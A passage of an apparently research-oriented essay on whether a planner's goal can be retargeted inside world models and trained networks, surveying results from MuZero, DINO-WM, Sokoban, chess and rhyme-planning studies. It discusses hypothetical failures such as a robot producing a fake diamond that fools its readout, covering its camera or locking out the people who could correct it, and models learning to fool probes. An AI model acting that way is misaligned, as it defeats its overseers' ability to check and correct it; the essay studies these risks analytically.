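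3. Add the new data to everything collected earlier.
4. Fit the model again to the whole collection.

To see why this helps, let J(π) be the true cost of a policy π and Ĵ(π) the cost that the model predicts. Let π̂ be the policy the planner chose and π′ any rival. Then:

J(π̂) − J(π′) = [J(π̂) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π′)] + [Ĵ(π′) − J(π′)]

The middle part is zero or less if the search found the policy with the lowest cost under the model. The first part is the model's error about the chosen policy, and the last is its error about the rival. Each of these errors is at most H/2 times the model's average forecast error over the states and actions that the corresponding policy visits, where H grows with the range of possible costs and with how far ahead the planner looks. This bound requires a small error only along these two policies, whereas the 2ε bound for long searches required a small error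 on every plan.

A model trained on fixed recordings can have a low average error on them and still be very wrong in the states a policy visits. Suppose fast movements make up one frame in a thousand of the recordings, and the model is completely wrong about them and right about everything else. Its average error on the recordings is a thousandth of the maximum. If a policy spends half its time on fast movements, the model's average error on the states it visits is half the maximum, which is 500 times as large. Ross and Bagnell show that for fixed data this ratio has no upper limit in general. Once half of the new data come from the policy itself, the model's error on the states the policy visits is at most twice its average error on those data, so the bound no longer depends on the ratio.

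The resulting guarantee covers the best of the policies that the procedure produces over its rounds:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + s + c·H·(ε + r)

Here s is the search's average shortfall, ε is the smallest average error that any available model achieves on all the collected data, and r is the learning rule's shortfall, which shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. The factor c measures how much more often some state and action occur under the rival than in the exploration data. In Ross and Bagnell's summary, either the procedure finds good policies or no available model fits the collected data.

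The theorem also assumes that the planner knows the true cost function and that the system can be restarted after each trial, and both assumptions matter for the robot. The guarantee applies to the last policy by itself only if the distribution of states that successive policies visit converges.

Ross and Bagnell tested the procedure on a simulated helicopter that had to hover and then fly circles with its nose pointing at the centre. With each of the three exploration sources they used, the iterative procedure beat a model fitted once to fixed data. In hovering, the model fitted once did well with only one of the three sources, and the iterative procedure ended up better than the expert that supplied some of the data.

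### Overrated plans and underrated plans

The factor c remains because feedback corrects only overestimates. Suppose the robot's model overrates the flick at 0.98 and underrates sliding the diamond along the floor at 0.30. Sliding would work, but the model predicts that the diamond will jam on the door sill. The robot tries the flick, sees it fail and lowers the score. It then carries the diamond in slowly and succeeds, so it never tries sliding and never corrects the 0.30.

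Ross and Bagnell call the factor inevitable, since no method can be guaranteed to match a policy that spends most of its time where the data are rare. In their experiments, an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng took data from the expert's flights only in the first round and from the learned policies after that. It improved and then levelled off, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of exploration. For this reason, they keep exploration data at half of the total.

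Feedback corrects overrated plans more reliably than underrated ones, which is the better bias for a planner that might exploit its concepts. An overrated plan does harm, while an underrated one is usually just a missed opportunity. The two errors can combine, though. If the model underrates every way of getting the real diamond into the room, the liemond becomes the highest-scoring plan left, and after the robot builds it the reading of 0.98 confirms the forecast. Wei Dai's worry about planners that keep encountering bad plans is weaker for a robot that learns, because a failed plan loses its high score. The number of failures this takes depends on how broadly the model generalizes from each one. If ten overrated plans outscore the best sound one and each failure corrects only the plan that failed, the robot fails ten times, but it may fail only once if the model learns from one bad flick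 about all fast movements.

The planner also gets feedback only after it has acted. The theorem concerns average performance over many trials, and Ross and Bagnell tested their helicopter only in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Even there, they ended a training run when the helicopter strayed too far from hovering, because a real one would have had to recover from that. With one diamond and an open window, the robot gets no second try. It can practise on pebbles, which helps as far as pebbles behave like diamonds. Some actions also stop the feedback. If the robot covers the lens with a photograph, or locks out the people who could refit the readout, the data that would have shown the mistake never arrive.

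### Agents that learn from what they do

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, measured how much it matters whether an agent collects its own training data. They used DreamerV3, a program that learns a world model and then trains a policy entirely on the model's predictions. In each of 31 simulated tasks, mostly robot control, an "active" agent learned from its own attempts. A "passive" agent learned from the active agent's complete dataset. A "tandem" agent received the same batches as the active agent, in the same order, and differed only in its random starting weights.

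The copies generally did worse, and their models made larger errors on the paths they took themselves. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. Half the places along its final path had appeared at least 650 times in the stored data, compared with medians of 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. Feedback had corrected the active agent's mistakes as they arose, but the copies developed slightly different policies with different, untested mistakes. Giving the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every step closed most of the gap in some tasks and little of it in others, so part of the benefit comes from the match between a model and the policy that uses it.

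Passive agents that collected 10% of their data themselves usually did about as well as active ones. Chen and colleagues also let an agent collect data only when its model's error on its latest attempts exceeded 1.35 times the error on stored data. This reduced the average share of self-collected data to 5.67%, which is still about 57,000 steps in a run of a million. Data from an agent that sought out whatever its model predicted badly also helped. Data from skilled behaviour alone made matters worse, which is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's analysis, because an expert seldom visits the states where a learner goes wrong.

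These agents end up accurate about their own behaviour, but retargeting depends more on whether they are accurate about other things they could do, because a new goal requires new behaviour. The best-studied case is MuZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by searching inside a learned model. MuZero trains the model to predict rewards, future values and its own choices of move, but doesn't require it to predict what the board or screen will look like. It learns from games it plays itself, so all its knowledge comes from visited states.

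He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 20 to 30 copies of MuZero on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the model's predicted rewards with the true ones for every possible short sequence of actions. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error about it. On the first two tasks, models saved early in training also badly misjudged the better policies that the same agent adopted later. This is an example of the problem of underrated plans in a trained system. If the model doesn't predict that a better policy is better, a deeper search inside the model will not find that policy.

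MuZero normally searches under the guidance of a *policy prior*, a learned guess about which moves are worth considering. When He and colleagues replaced it with a prior that treats all moves alike, the search did much worse on the pole task than the same search with the true rules, and it failed completely on the other two tasks. With MuZero's own prior restored, planning improved on the prior alone in two of the three tasks, though only modestly. Measurements on the pole task showed that the prior, which corresponds to the agent's habits in Turner's terms, matters because it kept the search among sequences on which the model was accurate.

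Retargeting the planner would probably weaken that protection. If engineers changed the goal but not the prior, the search would still propose moves suited to the old goal. If they also retrained the prior, the search would reach states where the agent had never acted. The accuracy gained from earlier experience would not carry over to those states, so the agent would need new experience there.

A model can also become less accurate on states it visited earlier in training. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero on five games together with a decoder, a network that turns its latent states back into pictures. Pictures decoded from recent positions were mostly accurate, with some blurred or missing objects in the Atari games. Pictures of positions from the beginning of the same agent's training were worse, with phantom stones on the Go board and missing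 ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The agent had visited such states but no longer played that way. The decoder may have caused some of these errors, since it had the same training history. Ross and Bagnell's procedure guards against this by keeping every past observation, but its training set keeps growing.

Feedback does not let a model predict what the agent has had no chance to learn. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that does household tasks in a text game while a second copy predicts what the game will report after each action. When the report followed from what the agent had already seen, the prediction was exactly right 99.7% of the time on data held out from training. When the report revealed objects the agent had not yet seen, the prediction was right 26% of the time.

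### Retraining a planner that follows gradients

Gradient-based planning takes less compute than CEM, which finds a plan by sampling many action sequences. Because the world model is a smooth mathematical function, the planner can compute which small change to each number in a plan would lower the predicted cost. It makes all these changes at once and repeats. The attacks that get coloured blocks classified as a "tabby cat" work in the same way. Nothing in the method favours actions that resemble the training data, so each change can exploit an error in the model as easily as a fact about the world. Errors in early steps of the plan then feed into the forecasts of later ones.

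*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* compared DINO-WM's predictions with the simulator's next states. On the block-pushing task PushT, the model's error was larger on the gradient planner's plans than on the expert recordings. The study then tested two remedies, both of which continue training the predictor and keep the encoder frozen.

The first method is close to Ross and Bagnell's loop. The planner makes a plan, the simulator carries it out, and the model trains on the resulting states. The second method uses no simulator. For each recorded step, the researchers look for the small change to the latent state and action that most increases the model's prediction error, and they train the model to predict the original next state despite the change.

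The table gives the percentage of problems solved, using the better of the two gradient methods that the study tried.

| Task | How the planner acts | Original model | Retrained on the planner's own trajectories | Trained on perturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | One plan | 54 | 52 | 82 |
| PushT | Replanning | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| PointMaze | One plan | 24 | 20 | 70 |
| PointMaze | Replanning | 68 | 88 | 94 |
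| Wall | One plan | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| Wall | Replanning | 80 | 80 | 94 |

In a second set of runs, the last figures for PointMaze and Wall were 98% and 96%. Each figure comes from about 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. Retraining on the planner's own trajectories clearly helped in only one of the six rows. Training on perturbed data helped in all six, and with replanning it matched or beat CEM on the original model in about a tenth of the computing time. It also raised success on Reacher from 42% to 76%, and the score for pushing a piece of rope into shape from 18 to 39 out of 100.

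On PushT, the first remedy, retraining, removed the extra forecast error on planned trajectories, but the planner solved no more problems. The study's explanation is that gradient planning has a second weakness besides unfamiliar states. The predicted cost, plotted against possible plans, forms a surface with flat stretches and many shallow dips, where a planner that only moves downhill gets stuck. Training on perturbed data smooths this surface, and the study's plots for PushT show a broader basin around the best plan afterwards.

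Ross and Bagnell's theorem is consistent with this result because its bound includes the search's shortfall s. A gradient planner stuck in a shallow local minimum has a large shortfall, which more accurate forecasts don't reduce. The loop also fed back only each search's final plan, so the model got no data on the earlier plans the search passed through.

If that is right, the same retraining should help more when the planner searches better, and the CEM results give this some support. With replanning, retraining raised CEM's success rate from 90% to 96% on PointMaze and from 82% to 90% on Wall, and left it at 92% on PushT. With a single CEM plan, success rose from 78% to 90% on PushT but fell from 90% to 62% on PointMaze.

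The single CEM plans on Wall are the most informative, because the released data for that task contain the wrong positions that Tian and colleagues later traced. The original model scored 32%, well below the 74% in the DINO-WM paper. Training on perturbed data left it at 30%, while retraining on real outcomes raised it to 54%. This fits how the two remedies work. Perturbed data add no new facts about the world and only teach the model that small changes make little difference, which smooths the search without correcting systematic mistakes. Real outcomes can correct those mistakes, provided the recorded outcomes don't contain them too.

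The perturbation method could also teach the model something false in cases where small changes matter, such as a push just hard enough to tip a cup. The study found that large perturbations of the latent state could significantly hurt performance on Wall.

A fuller version of the loop would also retrain the planner. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes one for a planner that is a trained network. The planner runs in the real environment, and its trajectories, including failures, are added to the training data. The world model is retrained on that data, then the planner is retrained, and the cycle repeats. According to the paper, this should fix much of the error in scores that come from predicted states. In the paper's comparisons, however, the world model stays frozen while the planner trains.

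### Replanning after each step

Replanning is a faster kind of feedback that doesn't change the model. Each new search starts from a real state, so errors in the earlier forecast no longer matter. Only the next step or so has to go roughly as predicted, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's predictions are nearly exact over such short stretches.

In the table, replanning raises the original model's success by 22 points on PushT, 44 on PointMaze and 70 on Wall. The gain on Wall is larger than either kind of retraining adds to a single plan there. Replanning also helps CEM, which solved 54% of the Wall problems in Tian and colleagues' test with its first plan and 88% with a second. On TwoRoom, replanning raised success from 77% to 85%.

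Guei and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about MuZero, which also runs a new search at every move. Its latent states become less accurate as a simulated line of play gets longer, especially beyond the five steps checked in training, yet MuZero still plays well. They attribute this to the search making up for many of the model's errors, but find that very large search trees weaken its play.

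An agent that replans without updating its model will repeat the same misprediction. It also measures its progress with the planner's readout, so a robot halfway through building a liemond would take a new image after every step, judge that the work was going as forecast, and carry on.

### Feedback that could reach the readout

In several of these studies, feedback could not have corrected a classification error. Ross and Bagnell assume that the cost function is known and correct. The DINO-WM experiments keep the encoder frozen and score each state by its distance from the goal image, so retraining changes the predicted state ẑ but not the readout c. A fake that matched the image would still count as a success, however much experience the model was trained on.

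The game-playing and robot agents also received rewards from their environments. MuZero's estimates of value learn from the rewards and results of its games, and DreamerV3 learns to predict rewards, among other things. The clearest example is Gao and colleagues' agent, which receives a 1 if it completes its household task within 40 steps and a 0 if it doesn't. A network called the *critic* learns, mainly from these results, to estimate the chance of success from any state, so it serves as the readout. Suppose the task is to put a clean plate in a cabinet, and the critic gives a high rating to a state in which a dirty plate is in the cabinet. The rating is wrong even though the forecast of that state is accurate. Attempts that pass through that state end in 0, and the critic's rating of it falls.

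This corrected the critic only in part. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of actions available in the same situation, estimating each action's real chance of success by continuing to play after it. The critic ranked 57% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In the quarter of pairs where its two ratings differed most, it ranked 71% correctly. The critic still improved results when it chose among four proposed actions by looking at their real consequences, raising the success rate from 56.9% under a majority vote to 70.4%. With predicted consequences, the success rate was 66.4%. A search over four actions is very small, so these results don't show how the critic would perform with thousands of candidates.

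The reward in these games is y itself, the truth about whether the goal was met, computed by a check that programmers wrote to read the simulator's complete internal state. For the diamond, a person could replace this check by inspecting the room whenever the robot reports success. If the robot builds a liemond, the inspector scratches it and records a 0, and the engineers refit the readout. Ross and Bagnell's three-part argument extends to this case if the readout's average error on visited states is added to the forecast error. Inspection has the same asymmetry. It catches fakes that the readout overrates, because the robot produces them, but misses real diamonds that the readout underrates.

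Such a loop corrects only the errors that the inspector can detect. Each round removes the fakes that the inspector recognizes, so a growing share of the remaining high-scoring fakes are ones that pass inspection. A planner with a large search budget would reach those sooner. If the inspector judges by eye, the readout will come to match those visual judgments, and an object that passes both will keep its score. Weighing or scratching the stone would make such an object much harder to build. For a target like "what the user intends", the inspector's verdict is much of the available evidence, and borderline cases may have no right verdict.

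The frozen encoder also limits what feedback can correct. If it gives a diamond and a liemond the same latent state, no refitted readout can separate them, however many verdicts the engineers collect. The engineers would have to retrain the encoder or add a sensor, and then find the diamond concept again in the changed network.

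## Planning found inside trained networks, and attempts to redirect it

Engineers wrote most of the planners in the experiments so far, but Wentworth's proposal concerns a search that the network learned in training. Researchers have looked for such searches in networks that solve mazes, push boxes, play chess and write verse. They found planning and could often change a network's plan, but changing the plan's goal was much harder.

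### Whether there is a target to replace

Shah is doubtful about retargeting because comparing many options takes a lot of computation, and training favours networks that perform well with little. He therefore expects trained systems to rely mostly on heuristics tuned to their training tasks, and less on search. Even if a model compared a million plans, he thinks most of the work would be in generating them, which a new scoring rule would not change.

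Wentworth answered that good searches use heuristics too, and that a general search can produce its own by solving an easier version of the problem. If the walls of a maze are ignored, the shortest route between any two points is a straight line, and its length is a useful first estimate of the real distance. That heuristic depends on the maze and not on the destination, so it would survive a change of goal. Another participant offered a harder case, the chess program Stockfish, which combines a search with specialized ways of judging who is winning and tables of solved endgames. If Stockfish were asked to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever holds, the search would still run, but those judgments and tables would be of little use. A retargeted system might therefore pursue its new goal but do it poorly.

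Shah and Wentworth came closest to agreement on the idea that only the outermost search needs a new target. Shah found it plausible that a network could learn a search that calls itself on smaller problems, and he saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on such a network, though he expected difficulties in the details. He still thought real systems would be more specialized. He doubted, for example, that anyone could retarget a human adult's search, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought this was possible, since people already take on almost any job they are given. He added that most people act mostly from habit, so a person whose search pursued one fixed target would be very unlike a normal human.

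A critic of Wentworth's 2025 plan extended the comparison with humans by imagining an attempt to edit a person so that they would prove a famous theorem, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life. The critic thought that making the person enjoy number theory would only lead them to study it for a while. A century of research might make it possible to get someone to work on a chosen problem for ten minutes, as people sometimes do on a whim, before their habits, principles and attachments took over again. On this view, values are spread across the whole mind, and a search that accepts temporary tasks is not evidence of a slot that holds a lasting goal.

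Language models that reason at length before answering have complicated the argument. One participant said that if such a system generates many attempts and discards the bad ones, anyone can change its goal by changing the prompt or the program that judges the attempts. Shah agreed, adding that a prompt already redirects any chatbot. But he distinguished sharply between a system that does better with more thinking time and one with an explicit internal goal that engineers could overwrite. The experiments below test for the second kind.

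### Moving the cheese

The earliest of these experiments edited a network's internal record of its target. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the fork, predicted its choice 82% of the time.

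So the network had at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it followed. This fits the account of values that Turner, who supervised the project, gave in his debate with Shah.

Halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In eleven of them, the high values moved with the cheese. The researchers set one number in one of these eleven channels to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 numbers unchanged. The network then often moved to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

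To measure the effect, they aimed the edit at each square and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps leading there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracked cheese in ways they had not found. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to steer the network toward.

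The edit therefore partly redirected the network, including toward places where it had never encountered cheese in training. But it probably changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, not its goal. When the researchers copied the activity of the eleven channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network behaved as if the cheese were in that other location. Its most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the copied activity came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. For the diamond robot, the equivalent would be a photograph placed further inside the machine instead of over the lens.

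A second method came closer to changing the goal itself. The researchers computed the difference between the network's activity in a maze with cheese and without it. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, while adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the network there, and subtracting it did nothing. These edits strengthened or weakened goals the network had already learned in training. The study didn't show that the network compares possible routes, and it involved no search for situations in which the cheese channels are most active, so it gives no evidence on whether a planner would exploit them.

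### Plans that researchers can rewrite

The evidence for a learned search is much stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it neither a world model nor a planner, but its network runs several rounds of computation before each move.

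They guessed that such an agent would track, for each square of the board, the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Simple linear readouts recovered both directions far better from the network's activity than from the board. When drawn as arrows, these readouts usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent dropped some that ran into walls. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps first, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

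They then edited the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without the edit, the agent took the short route. The edit added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edit with vectors from untrained readouts.

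| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same edit, untrained vectors | Box goes the long way | Same edit, untrained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained vectors varied greatly between sets, so only large gaps mean much. The edits work, and the arrows decoded after an edit suggest that the agent formed a different plan and then carried it out. Its goal stayed the same, since it still put every box on a target.

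*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how an agent of the same design builds its plans. Of its 96 channels, 59 store the plan directly. For example, a high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. Erasing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. Editing the box channels produced a chosen alternative move 86% of the time, slightly more often than editing through a trained readout (83%). For the channels that hold the agent's own path, direct editing worked 53% of the time and editing through a readout 21%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the readouts also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. An accurate readout of the diamond could likewise respond partly to variables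 that the robot's planner never uses.

The search is visible in the network's weights. Some weights start short pieces of path beside boxes and targets, and others extend each piece one square at a time. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it, so the search can try another route. If a square has two candidate directions, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a *mesa-optimizer*, which *Risks From Learned Optimization* defines as a trained network that itself optimizes for a goal.

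They also found a small mismatch between the reward and what the network learned to prefer. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step during training, but the plan channels don't represent route length. The agent normally takes short routes because the search completes them first. When the researchers planted two unfinished routes, each missing two squares, the agent chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one.

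This supports Wentworth's view that training can produce a search, and Shah's view that the search would be specialized. The goal enters through the weights that start paths at target squares. An engineer could perhaps write a false target into the network and send a box to an empty square, much as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese. But the whole procedure serves to connect boxes to targets, so it has no obvious place to write a different sort of goal, such as keeping the boxes apart. Neither Sokoban study tried to write one.

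Taufeeque and colleagues pushed the search well beyond its training. The agent had learned on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on much larger ones its plans faded before they reached the target. According to the appendix, multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve one level enlarged to 40 by 40. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for a level of that size got stuck in a loop, and activity elsewhere on the board changed at random from step to step. The main text instead gives 1.4 as the factor that worked. In both accounts, the network had trouble building routes, and the larger boards did not challenge its concept of a target square.

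### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models offer something closer to a replaceable goal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote a next line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before it began that line. The researchers then removed that concept or inserted another, such as "green". According to Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, these edits changed both the final word and the words leading up to it, so the model reached the new end point by a different route.

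Hanna and Ameisen wanted to know how common this is. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). Being able to predict a future word from a readout is not enough for them, because a model that always counted 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass that test without planning. Two other studies also test by intervening. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls a position in the network a causally active planning site only if swapping in activity from a run aimed at another rhyme redirects the output. *What's the plan?* (2026) tests backward planning by deleting the last word of a line and checking which rhyme the model supplies.

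Hanna and Ameisen studied five open models of the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing "an" over "a" requires anticipating "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably, and its features for "accountant" were active before it produced the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at producing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many failures, even in the middle-sized models.

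Rhyming couplets were harder to redirect. The researchers had the models complete couplets from 985 opening lines, then multiplied the features for the expected rhyme by −3 and those for a different rhyme by 7. The largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly high rate given that it rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without interference. But it did not rebuild the rest of the line around the new ending. When the researchers removed the last word and let the still-edited model finish the line, it supplied the new rhyme as often after the words it had written without the edit as after those it had written under the edit.

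Some longer-range planning did appear when the models were steered toward a particular word in the middle of children's stories. The larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit that word, such as "in the night". This happened in a minority of cases and depended heavily on the strength of the steering.

The factors of −3 and 7, chosen by trial, push the features well away from the values the model had computed. This tests whether a strong signal still steers the model, but not whether a concept keeps its meaning under optimization. "Rhymes with *-ayed*" means the same thing in any line, and the model wasn't searching for lines that would score highest on it.

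Hanna and Ameisen also found that models used different mechanisms to plan for "a" or "an" than to plan for a rhyme. They expect a model to learn each kind of planning when it is common and useful enough in training. This is closer to Shah's view than to a single search that takes any goal. However, the models they studied are small, and both forward and backward planning improved with size. They suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because a model has to deal with the consequences of its own poor planning.

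### When the search finds the answer and the network does something else

Even if engineers located a network's internal search and retargeted it, that search might not control what the network does. The clearest evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally chooses moves with a hand-written search that uses a neural network, but the network can also pick a move by itself in a single pass.

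In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues showed that the network considers future moves on its own. They used 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, ran the network on it, and copied the activity for one square into the run on the original board. The square where the player's second move would land mattered far more than most. Replacing its activity lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. A readout identified that second move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the evidence to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and found signs that the network considers several lines of play.

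These edits interfered with the look-ahead and made the network play worse. They didn't aim it at anything else.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each of its layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The look-ahead worked normally in the forgotten puzzles, though its measured effects were somewhat smaller. The winning move was usually a sacrifice, and the last layers replaced it with a quiet, safe move.

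To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, they shifted activity near the end of the network to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved. The program's own search, which supplies the training targets, would have put 93% of its weight on the right move in the forgotten puzzles, so the preference didn't come from a flaw in the training objective. Safe play is sensible in most positions, and the network carried it over to kinds of positions it had probably never seen in training.

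A retargeted robot could fail in the same way. Its search might choose to fetch the diamond while later parts of the network, still tuned to its old task, send the arm somewhere else. The override could also protect against exploitation, since a strong habit of ordinary behaviour would block an ingenious liemond as well as an ingenious rescue. Turner expects habits to give similar protection, but in chess the habit suppressed the right moves. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes more broadly that finding a mechanism and confirming its causal role doesn't guarantee control of the behaviour, and that an edit that works in one model may fail in another.

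### Training a model on its own readouts

No experiment above put a readout under heavy optimization. Some researchers have done so by using a readout of a model's internal features as the reward in training, and a few have checked afterwards whether the readout still worked. Training optimizes by adjusting the model's weights over many examples, whereas a planner leaves the weights unchanged and searches for one plan that scores well.

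*Features as Rewards* (2026) applies this to hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. A stronger model with web access labelled the factual claims in the model's answers as supported or not. Small readouts called probes then learned to find factual claims and predict their labels from the internal activity of a frozen copy of the model. During reinforcement learning, the model then tried ways of handling doubtful claims, and the probes supplied the reward.

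Goodfire, an interpretability company, acknowledges in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that naive training against a probe ruins the probe, because the model learns to fool it without changing the behaviour. When Goodfire instead ran the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model, it found that the method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. To the company's surprise, the probe could also still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

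The diamond robot's three kinds of failure help explain the difference. If the probe reads the model in training, training can raise the score by changing the activity that feeds the probe, which amounts to tampering. If the probe reads a frozen copy, the score can rise only when the text changes. Classification errors are still possible, since the frozen copy may represent some false statements as true, but the reported drop in hallucinations suggests that such errors didn't dominate. Separately, the probe remained accurate on the trained model, which suggests that training left the relevant features roughly where they were.

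Others have frozen the readout for similar reasons. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes several language-model agents that answer questions from retrieved documents and earn a reward based on internal features linked to hallucination. The network that computes this reward stays fixed so that its calibration doesn't shift as the agents change. The paper leaves updating that network during training to future work.

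A readout's accuracy after training can mislead if nobody checks it by other means. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), researchers trained models so that their written reasoning would agree better with what a probe read from their internal activity. Agreement could improve because the internal computation had changed, or only because the model had learned to satisfy the probe. To tell which, they intervened on the models' internals before and after training and counted how often the output changed. The effect varied by task and was smaller over the whole test set than among the cases where agreement had improved, but it suggested that the internal computation had changed.

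Goodfire proposes a more general safeguard, training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. This helps to the extent that the two sets don't share mistakes.

These results are encouraging for retargeting, but indirect. Training an unfrozen model is a harsher test in one respect, because it can corrupt a readout by changing the network beneath it, which a planner could do only if its plans affected its own weights. But a planner can use its whole search on one situation, while reinforcement learning usually samples a limited number of answers to each prompt and gradually shifts the model toward the better ones. Reinforcement learning might therefore never find a rare false statement that the probe rates very highly.

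## How to test whether a retargeted search exploits its target

A direct test would aim a planner at a concept that people chose and then let it search a single situation very hard. The test needs five parts:

1. A simulator that records the truth, such as whether a real diamond is in the room.
2. A search that researchers have located, either because they wrote it or because they found it inside a trained network.
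3. A concept that they have located in the same system, with a readout for it.
4. An edit that makes the search pursue the readout.
5. A search budget that they can raise while everything else stays the same.

Even a capable model can misjudge success, so a simulator is a safer judge. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a model that interprets images and text to reward a simulated robot for assembling a nut. The rewards rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model often rewarded it for success too early.

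No published study appears to have retargeted a network's learned search and then measured how much the search exploits its new target. Several studies supply some of the five parts, and three proposed designs could combine them.

### A concept readout as a planner's goal

The easiest design to build uses a hand-written planner and changes only its goal. In a simulated room, a robot arm can handle a diamond, some glass and foil, and a card showing the diamond on its stand. The simulator records what every object is made of. A world model such as DINO-WM learns from recordings of the arm, and the researchers fit a readout for "a diamond is in the room" to its latent states. CEM then searches for the plan with the highest reading instead of the plan that ends nearest to a goal picture.

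Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, made an edit of this kind. The planner used a copy of LeWM and had to reach places in TwoRoom a hundred steps away. When it minimized the usual quantity, the distance to the goal picture's latent state, it reached 13 of 50 goals. Singh then fitted a linear readout of the agent's position to the latent states, without further training the world model, and had the planner minimize the distance between positions instead. It reached 44 of 50 goals. So a planner can pursue a concept that the network already represents. But position is a very concrete concept, and Singh didn't vary the number of plans the planner compared.

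In the same study, Singh also trained a small network on real frames to estimate how many steps separate two frames. The planner applies this network to predicted states. With the weights that LeWM's developers released, the network's average error rose from 10 frames on real states to 18 on predicted ones. Training it on both kinds of state removed most of the difference, but the planner still reached only 17 of 50 goals with it, compared with 35 with the simpler position readout. For the diamond, researchers should therefore start with a linear readout and fit it to predicted states as well as recorded ones.

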